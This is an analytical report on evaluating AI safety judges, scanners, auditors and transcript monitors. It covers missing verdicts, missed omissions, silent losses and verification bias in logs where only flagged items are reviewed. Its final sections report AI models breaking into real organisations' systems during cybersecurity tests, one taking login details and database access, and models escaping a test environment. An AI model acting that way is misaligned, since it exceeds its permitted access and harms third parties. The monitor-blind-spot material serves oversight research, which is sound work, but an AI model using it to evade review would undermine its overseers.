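Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which classifies feedback as invalid if at least four judges call it invalid, and as valid otherwise. Its largest error was 2.8 points after the repairs, and the missing labels had made little difference to it before then. They recommend this rule partly because it is robust to missing data. However, it counts a missing vote as a vote for "valid", which is absence-as-pass. This did little harm to the overall rate because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, but the rule caught only 30.9% of that invalid feedback.

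The same could happen in a safety test where violations are rare. Counting missing votes as votes for "clean" might hardly change the violation rate, unless votes are missing mainly on harmful outputs, but it could still cause individual violations to pass.

### When is a default label defensible?

When the judge gives no verdict on a case, an evaluator can assign a *default label*, a verdict chosen in advance for all such cases. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*. They tested eight models on RedVox, a benchmark of harmful and stereotyped requests, many of them spoken, in five European languages, and used GPT-5.5 as the judge.

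OpenAI's moderation service flagged 300 of more than 62,000 cases (0.5%), and the judge left them ungraded. Savoldi and colleagues checked 50 of the 300 responses by hand and found them all safe. They then labeled all 300 "related", "safe/fair" and "refusal". The other 250 therefore count as safe even though the judge didn't grade them and, as far as the account shows, no person did either.

The judge received each response together with the request that prompted it, so a harmful request could have set off the filter even when the response was safe. "Safe" is a reasonable guess for the remaining 250 if the requests set off the filter, but the worst possible guess if the responses did. The manual inspection supports the first explanation.

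If the 50 responses were a random sample, finding no harmful ones is compatible with a harmful rate of up to about 6% by the rule of three, or about 15 of the 250. Even if all 250 were harmful, the overall share of unsafe responses would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, from about 8%. Savoldi and colleagues also report that the flagged cases were spread evenly across models and languages, so the default is unlikely to have changed a ranking. The same 0.4-point rise would matter more for GPT-realtime-2, whose unsafe rate is about 1%.

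The labels are also the most favourable ones available. RedVox distinguishes a model that understands a harmful request and responds safely from one that is "safe by accident" because it misunderstood. The "related" label puts all 300 cases in the better group. Savoldi and colleagues dropped the "refusal" category because a model can behave well without refusing, for example by arguing against a stereotype, so that label had no effect on the main results.

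Savoldi and colleagues describe the impact of the default as minimal and conservative. It is conservative for their main claim, that speech models have safety problems, because any mistake in the default would hide some of those problems. For a reader deciding whether a model is safe enough to use, the same mistakes would make the model look safer than it is. The team could have removed this uncertainty by labelling the remaining 250 cases by hand, and it had already annotated 250 other cases to validate the judge.

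RedVox's default of "safe" is defensible because it affects few cases, someone checked a sample, and the paper gives both numbers, so a reader can work out the largest error it could cause. Without the check, the small number of cases would still limit the error, but labeling them "safe" would be a guess.

The same default, counting a missing verdict as safe, would be indefensible if the judge gave no verdict on most of the test. Claude Fable 5 gave none on 408 of 576 unsafe prompts in the African languages. If Azime and colleagues had kept it as their judge and labelled those 408 responses safe, they could not have reported more than 29% of responses as unsafe, even if the judge had graded all the others unsafe. A manual check would help here as well. If 50 responses drawn at random from the 408 all proved safe, about 24 unsafe ones could remain, or 4% of the 576. But a judge that gives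 no verdict in seven cases out of ten should be replaced, however the missing cases are labelled.

An unfavourable default needs checking too, as the jump from 7.6% to 26.6% in Weng and colleagues' test of safety judges showed.

### What to report about a judge

Menezes and colleagues corrected their results by printing the number of scored answers beside each average and adding a count of the judge's refusals for each model. The Manacá model's safety entry could read "9.00, from 4 of 6 answers; 2 judge refusals". They recommend that anyone using a judge on sensitive material record its refusal rate for every item as well as the average score.

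Every category needs its own count of missing verdicts, because a total can hide where they occur. Claude Fable 5 returned a verdict on 53% of all judgments in the African languages, but on only 29% of those for unsafe prompts. Comparisons between languages or models also need separate counts, because a judge that returns verdicts more often for one than for another is not grading them on the same cases.

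The report should list refusals and blocks, parse failures, and empty replies separately where the evaluator can tell them apart, because they need different fixes. If the evaluator used a default label, the report should state the label, how many cases received it, how many of those a person checked, and what the check found.

Garware and Zisad ask evaluators to describe their parser and any conversion of its output. For every category with accuracy below 50%, they also ask evaluators to explain whether the model answered wrongly, produced nothing, or gave an answer that the parser missed. In a safety test, evaluators should also read a sample of the judge's raw replies when the result is good, because a broken parser may have caused it.

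## What does a report with no findings show?

Many review tools, such as code scanners and models that audit other agents' work or check text for errors, list only the problems they find. An empty report may mean that the item is clean, that the tool missed a defect, or that the software lost the item or the finding. How strongly an empty report suggests that the item is clean depends on the tool's *detection rate*, the share of defective items it flags.

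### How scanners lose real flaws

Evron studied 12 open-source scanners that use language models to look for vulnerabilities in code, reading the source code of one specific version of each and running some stages on planted inputs. Evron found 13 points where a scanner can lose a real vulnerability, either before the model sees the code or after it has replied. Four of these could occur in almost any evaluation.

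Scanners can skip files because of their names. Python files usually have names ending in `.py`, and a scanner called OpenAnt selects them by that ending. It therefore never reads a Python program saved as `bin/deploy`, although Linux will run the program whatever its name. Six of the 12 scanners select files by their endings, though one does so only when it reviews proposed changes.

A scan limit can also leave code unchecked. OpenAnt has an option to analyse only the highest-priority code, and the report doesn't record that the rest was skipped. A limit is sensible when every model call costs money, but an empty report then covers only the code above the cut-off. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review fetches a list of only the first 100 files in a proposed change. This rarely matters because the model receives the full text of the changes separately, except in a fallback mode for long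 inputs.

A scanner can discard a flaw that its model found because the model's reply was badly formatted. For example, ai-sast, a scanner from the car maker Rivian, accepts a finding only if the model's reply starts with "TRUE". A reply that began "Yes, an attacker could exploit this" would count as no vulnerability. Two other scanners, iris and RepoAudit, also treat replies they can't parse as containing no finding.

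The fourth cause is that the scanner reuses an old result. A scanner called raptor saves the model's verdicts and reuses them whenever it would otherwise send the model the same request. It doesn't check whether the scanner has changed since, and the saved verdicts never expire, so a "clean" verdict from a faulty version can still be reused after that version is replaced. VulnHunter, from the bank Capital One, has a resume option that skips any code repository with an existing results file. Evron ran it on such a repository, and it scanned nothing. If the code had become vulnerable in the meantime, the old clean result would have remained.

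A better model wouldn't prevent any of these losses, because they happen in the ordinary software around the model. How common they are is unknown, since Evron chose the 12 scanners as illustrations and did not measure how often they lose flaws in real repositories. Most of the examples come from OpenAnt and raptor, which Evron maintains and examined most closely. Counting only silent losses, six of the 13 types were found in just one scanner and three more in just two. The problems in OpenAnt and raptor have since been fixed, and Rivian has confirmed fixes of its own.

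### When is a loss silent?

Evron's test counts a loss as silent unless something that reaches the reader names the lost item or gives a count of skipped items that includes it. The test covers the report, the documented output files, any comment the scanner posts on a proposed change, and the program's exit status.

| Loss | What reaches the reader | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's scanner skips a file in a `tests` folder | A count of one exclusion under `tests` | Disclosed |
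| Claude Code Security Review discards a finding about a documentation file | The full finding, in the results file but not in the comment | Disclosed |
| OpenAnt skips a file whose name has no ending | A total of scanned files that is one lower | Silent |
| ai-sast skips `auth/login.py` because the path contains "log" | Nothing | Silent |

OpenAnt and ai-sast both print a notice, but only to the console. OpenAnt's lower total doesn't count as disclosure either, because a reader who sees "7 files" can't tell that there were eight.

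The test is lenient in counting the finding that Claude Code Security Review discarded as a disclosed loss, since someone who reads only the comment on a proposed change would miss it. The test is also easier to apply to a planted file than to a real scan. If a report gives only a count of 300 skipped files, the reader knows that coverage is incomplete but not whether any of those files contained a flaw. Disclosing the skipped files also doesn't mean that anyone has examined them.

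Developers can check for such losses themselves. They can take a file in which the scanner finds a flaw, rename or move it without changing what the program does, and scan it again. If the finding disappears, one of the scanner's rules has removed it. This test doesn't require a labelled dataset.

### An auditor that repeats what others report

An auditor can receive every report it is supposed to read and still add little. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each handled one step, filed a report and could raise an alarm. In the defective episodes, one step either introduced a quantity that contradicted earlier records or left out a required document. A separate auditor model, Qwen3-30B, then read the agents' reports. In a neutral prompt, Arslan told it that there might or might not be a defect and that reporting none was acceptable.

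The table shows how often the auditor claimed that there was a defect. Arslan ran the simulation with two different models as agents.

| Type of episode | GPT-4.1 mini agents | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no agent raised an alarm (7,996 in total) | 0% | 0% |
| Clean, an agent raised a false alarm | 34.6% of 2,868 | 74.7% of 281 |
| Defective, with or without an alarm | 42.1% of 4,000 | 40.4% of 3,999 |

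The auditor made no false allegations in the 7,996 clean episodes where no agent had raised an alarm. A program that always printed "no defect" would have done equally well. Judging how informative the auditor's silence is requires its detection rate in defective episodes where no agent had raised an alarm, which Arslan does not report.

The auditor could reach the overall detection rate of about 42% without catching any defect that the agents missed. Suppose the agents raised an alarm in 60% of the defective episodes. The auditor would reach 42% if it claimed a defect in 70% of those episodes and in none of the others. Its empty report would then add no evidence when the agents had raised no alarm. The auditor would also reach 42% if it caught that share of defects whether or not an agent had raised an alarm. In that case, its empty report would be moderate evidence that there was no defect.

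Several of Arslan's other results suggest that the auditor mostly follows the agents' reports. With Claude agents, it claimed a defect more often in clean episodes with a false alarm than in defective episodes. When Arslan tested other models as agents, a version of Qwen3-30B raised an alarm in only 3.7% of its calls on defective episodes. Three models raised none in 300 calls each, and wrote coherent reports such as "No irregularities found in the provided documentation and logs". These low rates are partly because agents early in the chain can't see a defect that arises later, but the two models Arslan chose as agents had the same limitation and raised alarms in 17.1% and 12.5% of their calls.

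Whether the auditor reports a nonexistent defect also depends on its instructions. In an earlier run, the prompt wrongly stated that someone had introduced a defect, and the auditor agreed in 62.3% of the silent clean episodes with GPT agents and 83.3% with Claude agents. Arslan treats this as compliance with a false premise and draws no conclusion from it about the auditor's accuracy.

In a further experiment, the auditor knew that there was a defect and had to name the step where it arose. Each alarm included the agent's own guess at the step. With GPT agents, when none of the guesses was right, the auditor found the right step in 4.1% of episodes. Deleting only the guesses from the reports raised this to 45.2%, and giving the auditor the raw documentation instead of the reports raised it to 60.3%. When one of the guesses was right, deleting them lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

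The auditor could therefore find many of the defects, but it relied on the agents' conclusions when it had them. If the agents all overlook a defect, their reports may contain no trace of it. The study has a single author, its episodes are simulated, and the analysis behind the 7,996 silent episodes was exploratory. The study is a good reason to measure how often an auditor catches what others missed, but it doesn't provide that rate.

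### Judges that overlook what is missing

A text can be defective because of what it leaves out. AI scribes, for example, draft clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In three published audits of these notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice omissions.

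Fox and colleagues listed the facts that each consultation's transcript established, corrected a note against that list, and made copies of the note with one planted error each. They tested the judges on 495 pairs, each made up of a correct note and a flawed copy. The copy was missing a fact in 293 pairs and had an added or altered statement in the other 202. The judges read each note separately, alongside the transcript.

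The eight main judge designs all used the same model. They differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. Fox and colleagues measured how often each design rated the flawed note below its correct version, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 50%. The designs scored 79% to 94% when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

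Outside a test, the judge has to decide whether to flag a single note without a correct version to compare it with. The design that was best at ranking the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct notes, which is no better than chance. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness, the judge flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of correct notes.

Changing the judge's prompt helped little. The original prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it lowered the detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of correct notes with all three prompts. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs such a judge commercially.

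#### Why omissions are harder to find

A judge can check an added statement against the transcript, but to notice an omission it first has to come up with the missing fact. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for a similar result with answer keys, which list the acceptable answers to a question. Reviewer models found planted extra answers six to seven times as often as planted omissions. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for extra answers and 9 for omissions, and the confidence interval for omissions included zero.

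Earlier models struggled to identify missing text even when they had the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asking which ones were missing. The score, F1, combines the share of missing items that a model found with the share of its answers that were right. The best model averaged 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40.0% on changes to computer code. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and each scored at least 86%.

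Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the models' results considerably, but a reviewer can only do this if they already know where the gaps are. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for reviews that look for a single omission. The scores are out of date. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which includes a rerun of the benchmark, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best performers, is no longer available.

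Models that judge medical chatbots have the same weakness. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether answers to patients' questions left out important information. The judges' scores for telling complete answers from incomplete ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. More detailed prompts led the judges to call more answers incomplete but didn't make them better at telling the two apart. Even with the judges' help, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

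A language-model judge could correctly call an answer incomplete for the wrong reason. When a judge and the clinicians both considered an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only about a quarter of cases. On one of the two datasets, however, another language model used the clinicians' criteria to decide which answers were incomplete, so that comparison is partly between models.

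People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

#### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues restored some of the lost detection by splitting the question "is anything missing?" into smaller ones. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step grades how serious omitting each fact would be, and the judge then checks whether each one is in the note. The note is flagged if any critical fact is absent. A method that takes less compute puts the listing and checking into a single prompt and gives the model more room to reason. That prompt came from an automated search for better prompts.

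| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 2.7% (3 of 112) | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% (108 of 293) | 6.2% (7 of 112) | $0.046 |

The result also depends on how the software combines the answers. If it averages them into one score, a single missing fact among about 38 hardly changes that score. On a subset of the notes, averaging detected 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6% from the same answers, with the same rate of false alarms.

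Both methods still miss most omissions, and they do worst when a fact is missing from one place but appears elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. The separate steps caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. Whether these notes are defective is debatable, since a doctor who reads the whole note may still find the fact.

A physician reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which method had given which verdict, and sided with the separate steps every time. However, the physician is one of the paper's authors, and ten selected disagreements can't establish an error rate. The same physician also did a blind review of ten facts that the method had called critical and missing, and agreed that only one was critical. After seeing more context, the physician agreed on six. All ten mattered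 clinically, but the method seems to overstate their importance.

These results come mainly from one family of GPT models. With a Gemini model, one ordinary judge design flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of correct notes, so some judges can detect some omissions without a fact list. The Gemini judge was still much better at detecting added or altered statements.

### How far an empty report lowers the chance of a defect

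Bayes' rule shows how much a detection rate is worth to someone who receives an empty report. Let *p* be the chance of a defect before the check, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of items without a defect that the tool flags. The chance that an unflagged item has a defect is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

In a set of 565 notes from commercial AI scribes, a review panel had confirmed an omission in 87, or 15.4%. Fox and colleagues ran three of their methods on those 87 notes and on 174 notes in which the panel had confirmed no errors.

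In 1,000 notes like these, about 154 would have an omission and 846 would not. After Fox and colleagues adjusted its threshold for real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with an omission and 5.2% of those without. It would leave 906 notes unflagged, and 104 of them (11.5%) would have an omission. An empty report therefore lowers the estimated chance of an omission by only about four percentage points, from 15.4% to 11.5%.

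| Method | *d* | *f* | Notes flagged per 1,000 | Chance of an omission in an unflagged note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | 0 | 15.4% |
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% | 129 | 12.4% |
| Single prompt, adjusted threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% | 94 | 11.5% |
| Separate steps, original rule | 51.7% | 22.4% | 269 | 10.2% |
| Single prompt, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% | 505 | 4.6% |

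The last method makes an empty report much more reassuring, but it flags half of all notes. If a judge flagged notes with and without omissions equally often, the chance that an unflagged note had an omission would stay at 15.4%, however many notes the judge flagged.

Incomplete coverage also makes an empty report weaker evidence here. If a fault kept a random half of the notes from reaching the single prompt with the adjusted threshold, the chance that an unflagged note has an omission would rise from 11.5% to 13.6%. This calculation can't be done for Arslan's auditor where no agent has raised an alarm, because *d* is unknown.

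The percentages in the table are approximate. The panel may have missed some omissions, which would make 15.4% too low. The false-alarm rate comes from notes without confirmed errors, but the example applies it to every note without an omission, including some that contain other errors.

A second report with no findings further lowers the chance that a flaw exists only if the second check could catch a flaw the first one missed. In the main experiment, the ordinary judges repeated their verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time, so running one of them again adds little. Similarly, two scanners that skip files with unfamiliar names would both miss a flaw in one of those files.

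Planting defects is a convenient way to estimate *d*, but the estimate may not hold for real defects. With the same rule, the separate steps flagged 24.6% of notes with a planted omission and 51.7% of real notes with a confirmed one, while the false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 22.4%. Randomly checking real items that the tool did not flag avoids this problem, provided the reviewers can recognise the defects.

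## What can be concluded from logs in which only flagged items were checked?

Reviewers rarely look at items that a tool did not flag, because there are usually too many. For example, a company that runs an AI agent may use a *monitor* (a program or a second model) to read every transcript, and have people review only the transcripts it flags. The log then has a human verdict for each flagged transcript and none for the rest. If the company counts the rest as clean, its count of clean transcripts will include any violations the monitor missed.

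### A log of 10,000 transcripts

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain a violation. The monitor flags 200. Reviewers check those 200 without error and confirm a violation in 60.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged, not reviewed | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The company knows the first row of the table, but it doesn't know that 40 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts contain violations. If it counts all 9,800 as clean, it reports a violation rate of 60/10,000, or 0.6%, when the true rate is 1.0%.

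The log also makes the monitor seem better at detecting violations than it is. The monitor's detection rate, which medical researchers call *sensitivity*, is 60%. But the monitor flagged all 60 confirmed violations in the log, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. This would be true however many violations it missed, because the log includes only violations that it flagged.

Dropping the 9,800 unreviewed transcripts doesn't solve the problem. The remaining 200 have a violation rate of 30%, and the monitor's apparent sensitivity is still 100%. The monitor also appears to flag every clean transcript, because all 140 clean transcripts in the remaining set were flagged. Its true false-alarm rate is 140/9,900, or 1.4%.

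The log does show the monitor's *precision*, the share of its flags that are right. This is 60 out of 200, and it depends only on the transcripts that people read.

If a company relies on such a log, its figures can improve when its monitor gets worse. Suppose the company raises the monitor's threshold, and the monitor now flags only 80 of the same 10,000 transcripts, 40 of them correctly. The reported violation rate falls from 0.6% to 0.4%, precision rises from 30% to 50%, and apparent sensitivity stays at 100%, but true sensitivity drops from 60% to 40%. A better monitor would raise the reported violation rate, so the agent would seem to have become more dangerous.

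### The same error in medical testing

Medical researchers have studied this error, now known as *partial verification bias*, for decades. A screening test gives a quick result for everyone, but establishing who has the disease takes a more burdensome test. For example, doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test shows a high level of a certain protein, so they know little about how many men with low levels have cancer. In 1983, Begg and Greenes warned in *Biometrics* that leaving out unverified patients can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy, and that adjusting the estimates requires assumptions about how doctors chose the patients to verify.

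*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan appears to detect 91% of cancers (50 of 55) and to clear only 58% of healthy patients (35 of 60). Begg and Greenes's correction takes the cancer rate among biopsied patients and applies it to everyone with the same scan result. The rate is two-thirds for abnormal scans, which gives about 67 cancers among those 100 patients, and one-eighth for normal scans, which gives 50 among those 400. The scan therefore detects about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, and clears 350 of 383 healthy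 patients, or 91%. The uncorrected figures make the scan look better at detecting cancer, and more prone to false alarms, than it is.

The correction is possible only because 40 patients with normal scans had a biopsy. In the transcript example, nobody has read an unflagged transcript, so the same correction can't be made. The correction also assumes that biopsy results are missing at random among patients with the same scan result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a medical review, explains that this assumption fails if doctors also used other information about the patient to decide whom to biopsy. Similarly, if reviewers opened a few unflagged transcripts because users had complained, they would probably find violations more often than in typical unflagged transcripts.

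Many researchers have overlooked verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54%.

### Checking a random sample of the rest

The company in the example can estimate how many violations its monitor missed by having people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Suppose they read 500 of the 9,800 and find two violations. That is 0.4%, or about 39 missed violations across all 9,800. With the 60 violations the monitor caught, the estimated total is 99, the violation rate is 1.0%, and the monitor's sensitivity is 60/99, or about 61%.

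These estimates are close to the truth, but they rest on only two violations. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 5 to 141, so the true violation rate could be from about 0.65% to 2.0%, and the sensitivity from 30% to 93%. If the reviewers had found one violation instead of two, the estimated sensitivity would have been 75%, and with three, 51%. Reading 2,000 unflagged transcripts and finding eight violations would narrow the interval for sensitivity to roughly 44% to 78%.

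The sample of 500 also has about a 12% chance of containing none of the 40 missed violations. The estimated sensitivity would then be 100%, as in the original log, but the upper bound on missed violations would still be about 59, almost as many as the monitor caught.

Cronin and Vickers found a published example, a study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a test for a virus that causes cervical cancer. The study included 435 women, 122 of whom had the gold-standard examination. None of the examined women with a negative test had the disease. Cronin and Vickers calculate that if one of them had, the corrected sensitivity would have been 70%. By contrast, a heart study with 32 missed cases reported a corrected sensitivity of 65%, and the figure would have changed by only three percentage points with 25 or 40 missed cases.

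Their simulations suggest that the choice of items to check can matter more than the number. In a simulated screening programme with 5,000 people, they set the test's true accuracy at 0.75, meaning a 75% chance that it gives a sick person a higher score than a healthy one. Guessing would achieve 0.5. They then verified some of the people, corrected for the bias and repeated this 2,000 times.

| People verified | How verification was spread | Middle 95% of corrected estimates |
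|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mostly people with high test scores | 0.577 to 0.860 |
| 10% | Fairly evenly across scores | 0.677 to 0.820 |
| 60% | Almost nobody in the lowest three-tenths of scores | 0.552 to 0.819 |

Verifying 60% of people gave less reliable estimates than verifying 10%, because the 60% included hardly anyone with a low score. A company that reviews thousands of flagged transcripts but only ten unflagged ones can get unreliable estimates for a similar reason.

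A company might save money by having people check the flagged transcripts and a language model check the others. In medicine, this is called *differential verification*. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better gold standard for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better than it is at both detecting disease and clearing healthy people. The article gives the example of a study of scans for blood clots in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the standard X-ray examination of the blood vessels, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on seeing no evidence of a clot afterwards. The company's monitor could likewise look better than it is if the language model tended to overlook the same violations, much as Arslan's auditor mostly repeated the alarms that other agents had raised.

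### Weighting each review by its probability

The estimate of 39 missed violations uses *inverse probability weighting*. Each unflagged transcript had a 500/9,800 chance of review, so each violation found among them counts as 9,800/500, or 19.6. Flagged transcripts were certain to be reviewed, so each violation found among them counts as one. The estimated total is 60 + 2 × 19.6, or about 99 violations.

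Let *π* be the probability that people review a given item, and let *y* be 1 if the item contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated number of violations is the sum of *y*/*π* over all reviewed items. This works because a violation with a 5% chance of review enters the sum one time in 20 and counts as 20 when it does, so on average it counts once.

Weighting also lets a company concentrate its reviews where violations are most likely. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts scored just below the monitor's threshold. The company reviews half of these and one in 20 of the other 9,000, which makes 850 reviews. Reviewers find 15 violations in the borderline group and one among the rest. Each borderline violation counts as two and the other violation counts as 20, so the estimate is 50 missed violations, compared with the true number of 40. Without the weights, the company would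 apply the rate of 16 violations in 850 reviews, or 1.9%, to all 9,800 transcripts and estimate that the monitor had missed about 184.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that more human checks may not remove this error. The paper considers a company choosing between several versions of a service, such as customer support. A language model scores every case, and people check some of them, often those with uncertain or unusual scores. The unweighted average of the human verdicts can then settle on the wrong value, even with unlimited checks.

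Their corrected estimate starts from the model's score for every case and uses the human checks to measure how far the scores are off. For each case, it is

*F* + (*A*/*π*)(*Y* − *F*),

where *F* is the model's score, *A* is 1 if a person checked the case and 0 otherwise, *π* is the probability of a check, and *Y* is the human verdict. Averaging this over all cases gives the corrected rate. In the transcript example, *F* is 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. The calculation starts from 200 flags, subtracts the 140 false alarms and adds 39 for the two violations found in the random sample, which again gives 99.

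The method of Ao and colleagues requires a company to give every eligible case some chance of review, record that chance, and use it in the calculation. The choice of cases may depend on anything known before the review, including the model's score, but must otherwise be random. A usable log therefore has an entry for every transcript, reviewed or not, with the monitor's score, the probability of review, whether the random draw selected it, and the verdict if there is one. If reviewers opened whatever looked interesting, reconstructing the probabilities later is guesswork.

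A log that records which transcripts were selected for review also shows which of those have no verdict yet. Ao and colleagues warn that requesting more reviews than people can handle creates a backlog, and pending reviews cannot correct anything.

Very small review probabilities cause a different problem. A violation found in an item that had a 1% chance of review adds 100 to the estimated total. Ao and colleagues' method allows for this with wide confidence intervals, which include a correction term inversely proportional to the smallest permitted probability. In one test with four versions of a service, the intervals contained the true values in all 1,000 simulated runs but were never narrow enough to identify the best version within 2,000 rounds.

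### Items that nobody could have reviewed

Weighting can't correct for an item with no chance of review, because its weight would be 1/0. Suppose the company bars reviewers from 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts because they contain confidential customer data. The random sample represents only the other 8,800. Like any missing results, the 1,000 leave the violation rate uncertain by their share of the total, which here is ten percentage points, even if reviewers read all of the other 8,800.

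The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger case. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters were off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking of harmful exchanges and the logging, so no flagged traffic reached a reviewer.

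The Next Web doesn't report that anyone at Anthropic took the lack of flags from those platforms as a sign that the exchanges were harmless, so the case shows a gap in review rather than a misreading of missing flags. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and could make them eligible for review later, so the gap didn't have to be permanent.

Leaving items unchecked does no harm if their verdicts can't affect the conclusion. In one of Ao and colleagues' experiments, four versions of a system sorted 385 banking queries by topic, and all four gave the same answer to 338 of them. Whatever the right answers were, those queries could not change which version was the most accurate. Choosing a version within one percentage point of the best took an average of 222 human labels, but only 28 when just queries from the other 47 were checked. The 338 would still matter for measuring how accurate the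 chosen version was.

### An audit that found more misses than false alarms

An audit of job advertisements shows how good a labelling model can look to someone who checks only its flags. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a small language model read 35,618 LinkedIn postings, and it flagged 2,450 as fully remote. Compared with a field that employers fill in, 12% of those flags were wrong, but 86% of the apparent errors were remote jobs according to the postings' own text. The model's precision was about 95%.

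But employers had marked 4,787 postings as remote, and the model missed 2,637 of them (55%). Checking only the postings it flagged could not have uncovered any of these misses.

Farahat then audited 650 postings, both flagged and unflagged. Two readers, a language model and a person, judged them without seeing the salary or the first model's label. The audited postings included 73 misses and 14 false alarms. For the full set of postings, Farahat estimates about 21 misses for every false alarm. This ratio is much higher than 73 to 14 because an unflagged posting in the audit could represent up to about 300 others.

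The remote jobs the model missed also paid about 8% more than the ones it caught, among broadly comparable postings. This was apparently because the model tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and long postings tended to be for better-paid jobs. Farahat was trying to measure how much more remote jobs pay, and the model's labels made the difference look nearly 40% smaller than it was. In a test that treated the employers' field as correct, removing the misses eliminated this error, but removing the false alarms did not reduce it.

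A safety monitor could have the same weakness. If it overlooks single violations in long transcripts, and agents do their most consequential work in long transcripts, the violations it misses will be worse than those it catches. Farahat's study can't show whether this happens, since it doesn't involve safety, has one author and uses one main dataset.

About half of the missed postings contain nothing about where the work takes place, so a person reading the same text would have missed them too. Farahat's readers marked such cases "undetermined". The results are then calculated twice, once using the employer's field or a similar source where one exists, and once counting these postings as not remote. Transcript auditors can use the inconclusive verdict in the same way, because an agent can do harm that doesn't appear in the transcript.

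Farahat also found evidence, though only suggestive, that a person who could see the salaries was more inclined to label well-paid jobs as remote. Knowing whether the monitor raised a flag might sway reviewers in a transcript audit in the same way, so it would be sensible to hide this from them.

### Breaches found three months later

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and that the earliest incidents happened in April. Given the delay, someone may have mistaken a lack of alarms for evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

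Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name, taking login details and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data.

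Anthropic found the breaches by searching its own records, not through routine monitoring. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs.

In the stored transcripts of all four runs against the company with the matching name, the model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real. Yet neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open internet connection. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so the lack of complaints was not evidence of safety either.

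Anthropic's account shows that the company found the breaches late, but not that it had recorded the six runs as clean. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, but does not say how many transcripts anyone had reviewed before July or what those reviewers were looking for. A capture-the-flag test is designed to measure whether the model can find the hidden text. If reviewers checked only that, they did not check whether the model stayed inside the test environment.

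In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing supports this doubt, since the search began only after OpenAI's disclosure, but Anthropic might still have found the breaches later by other means.

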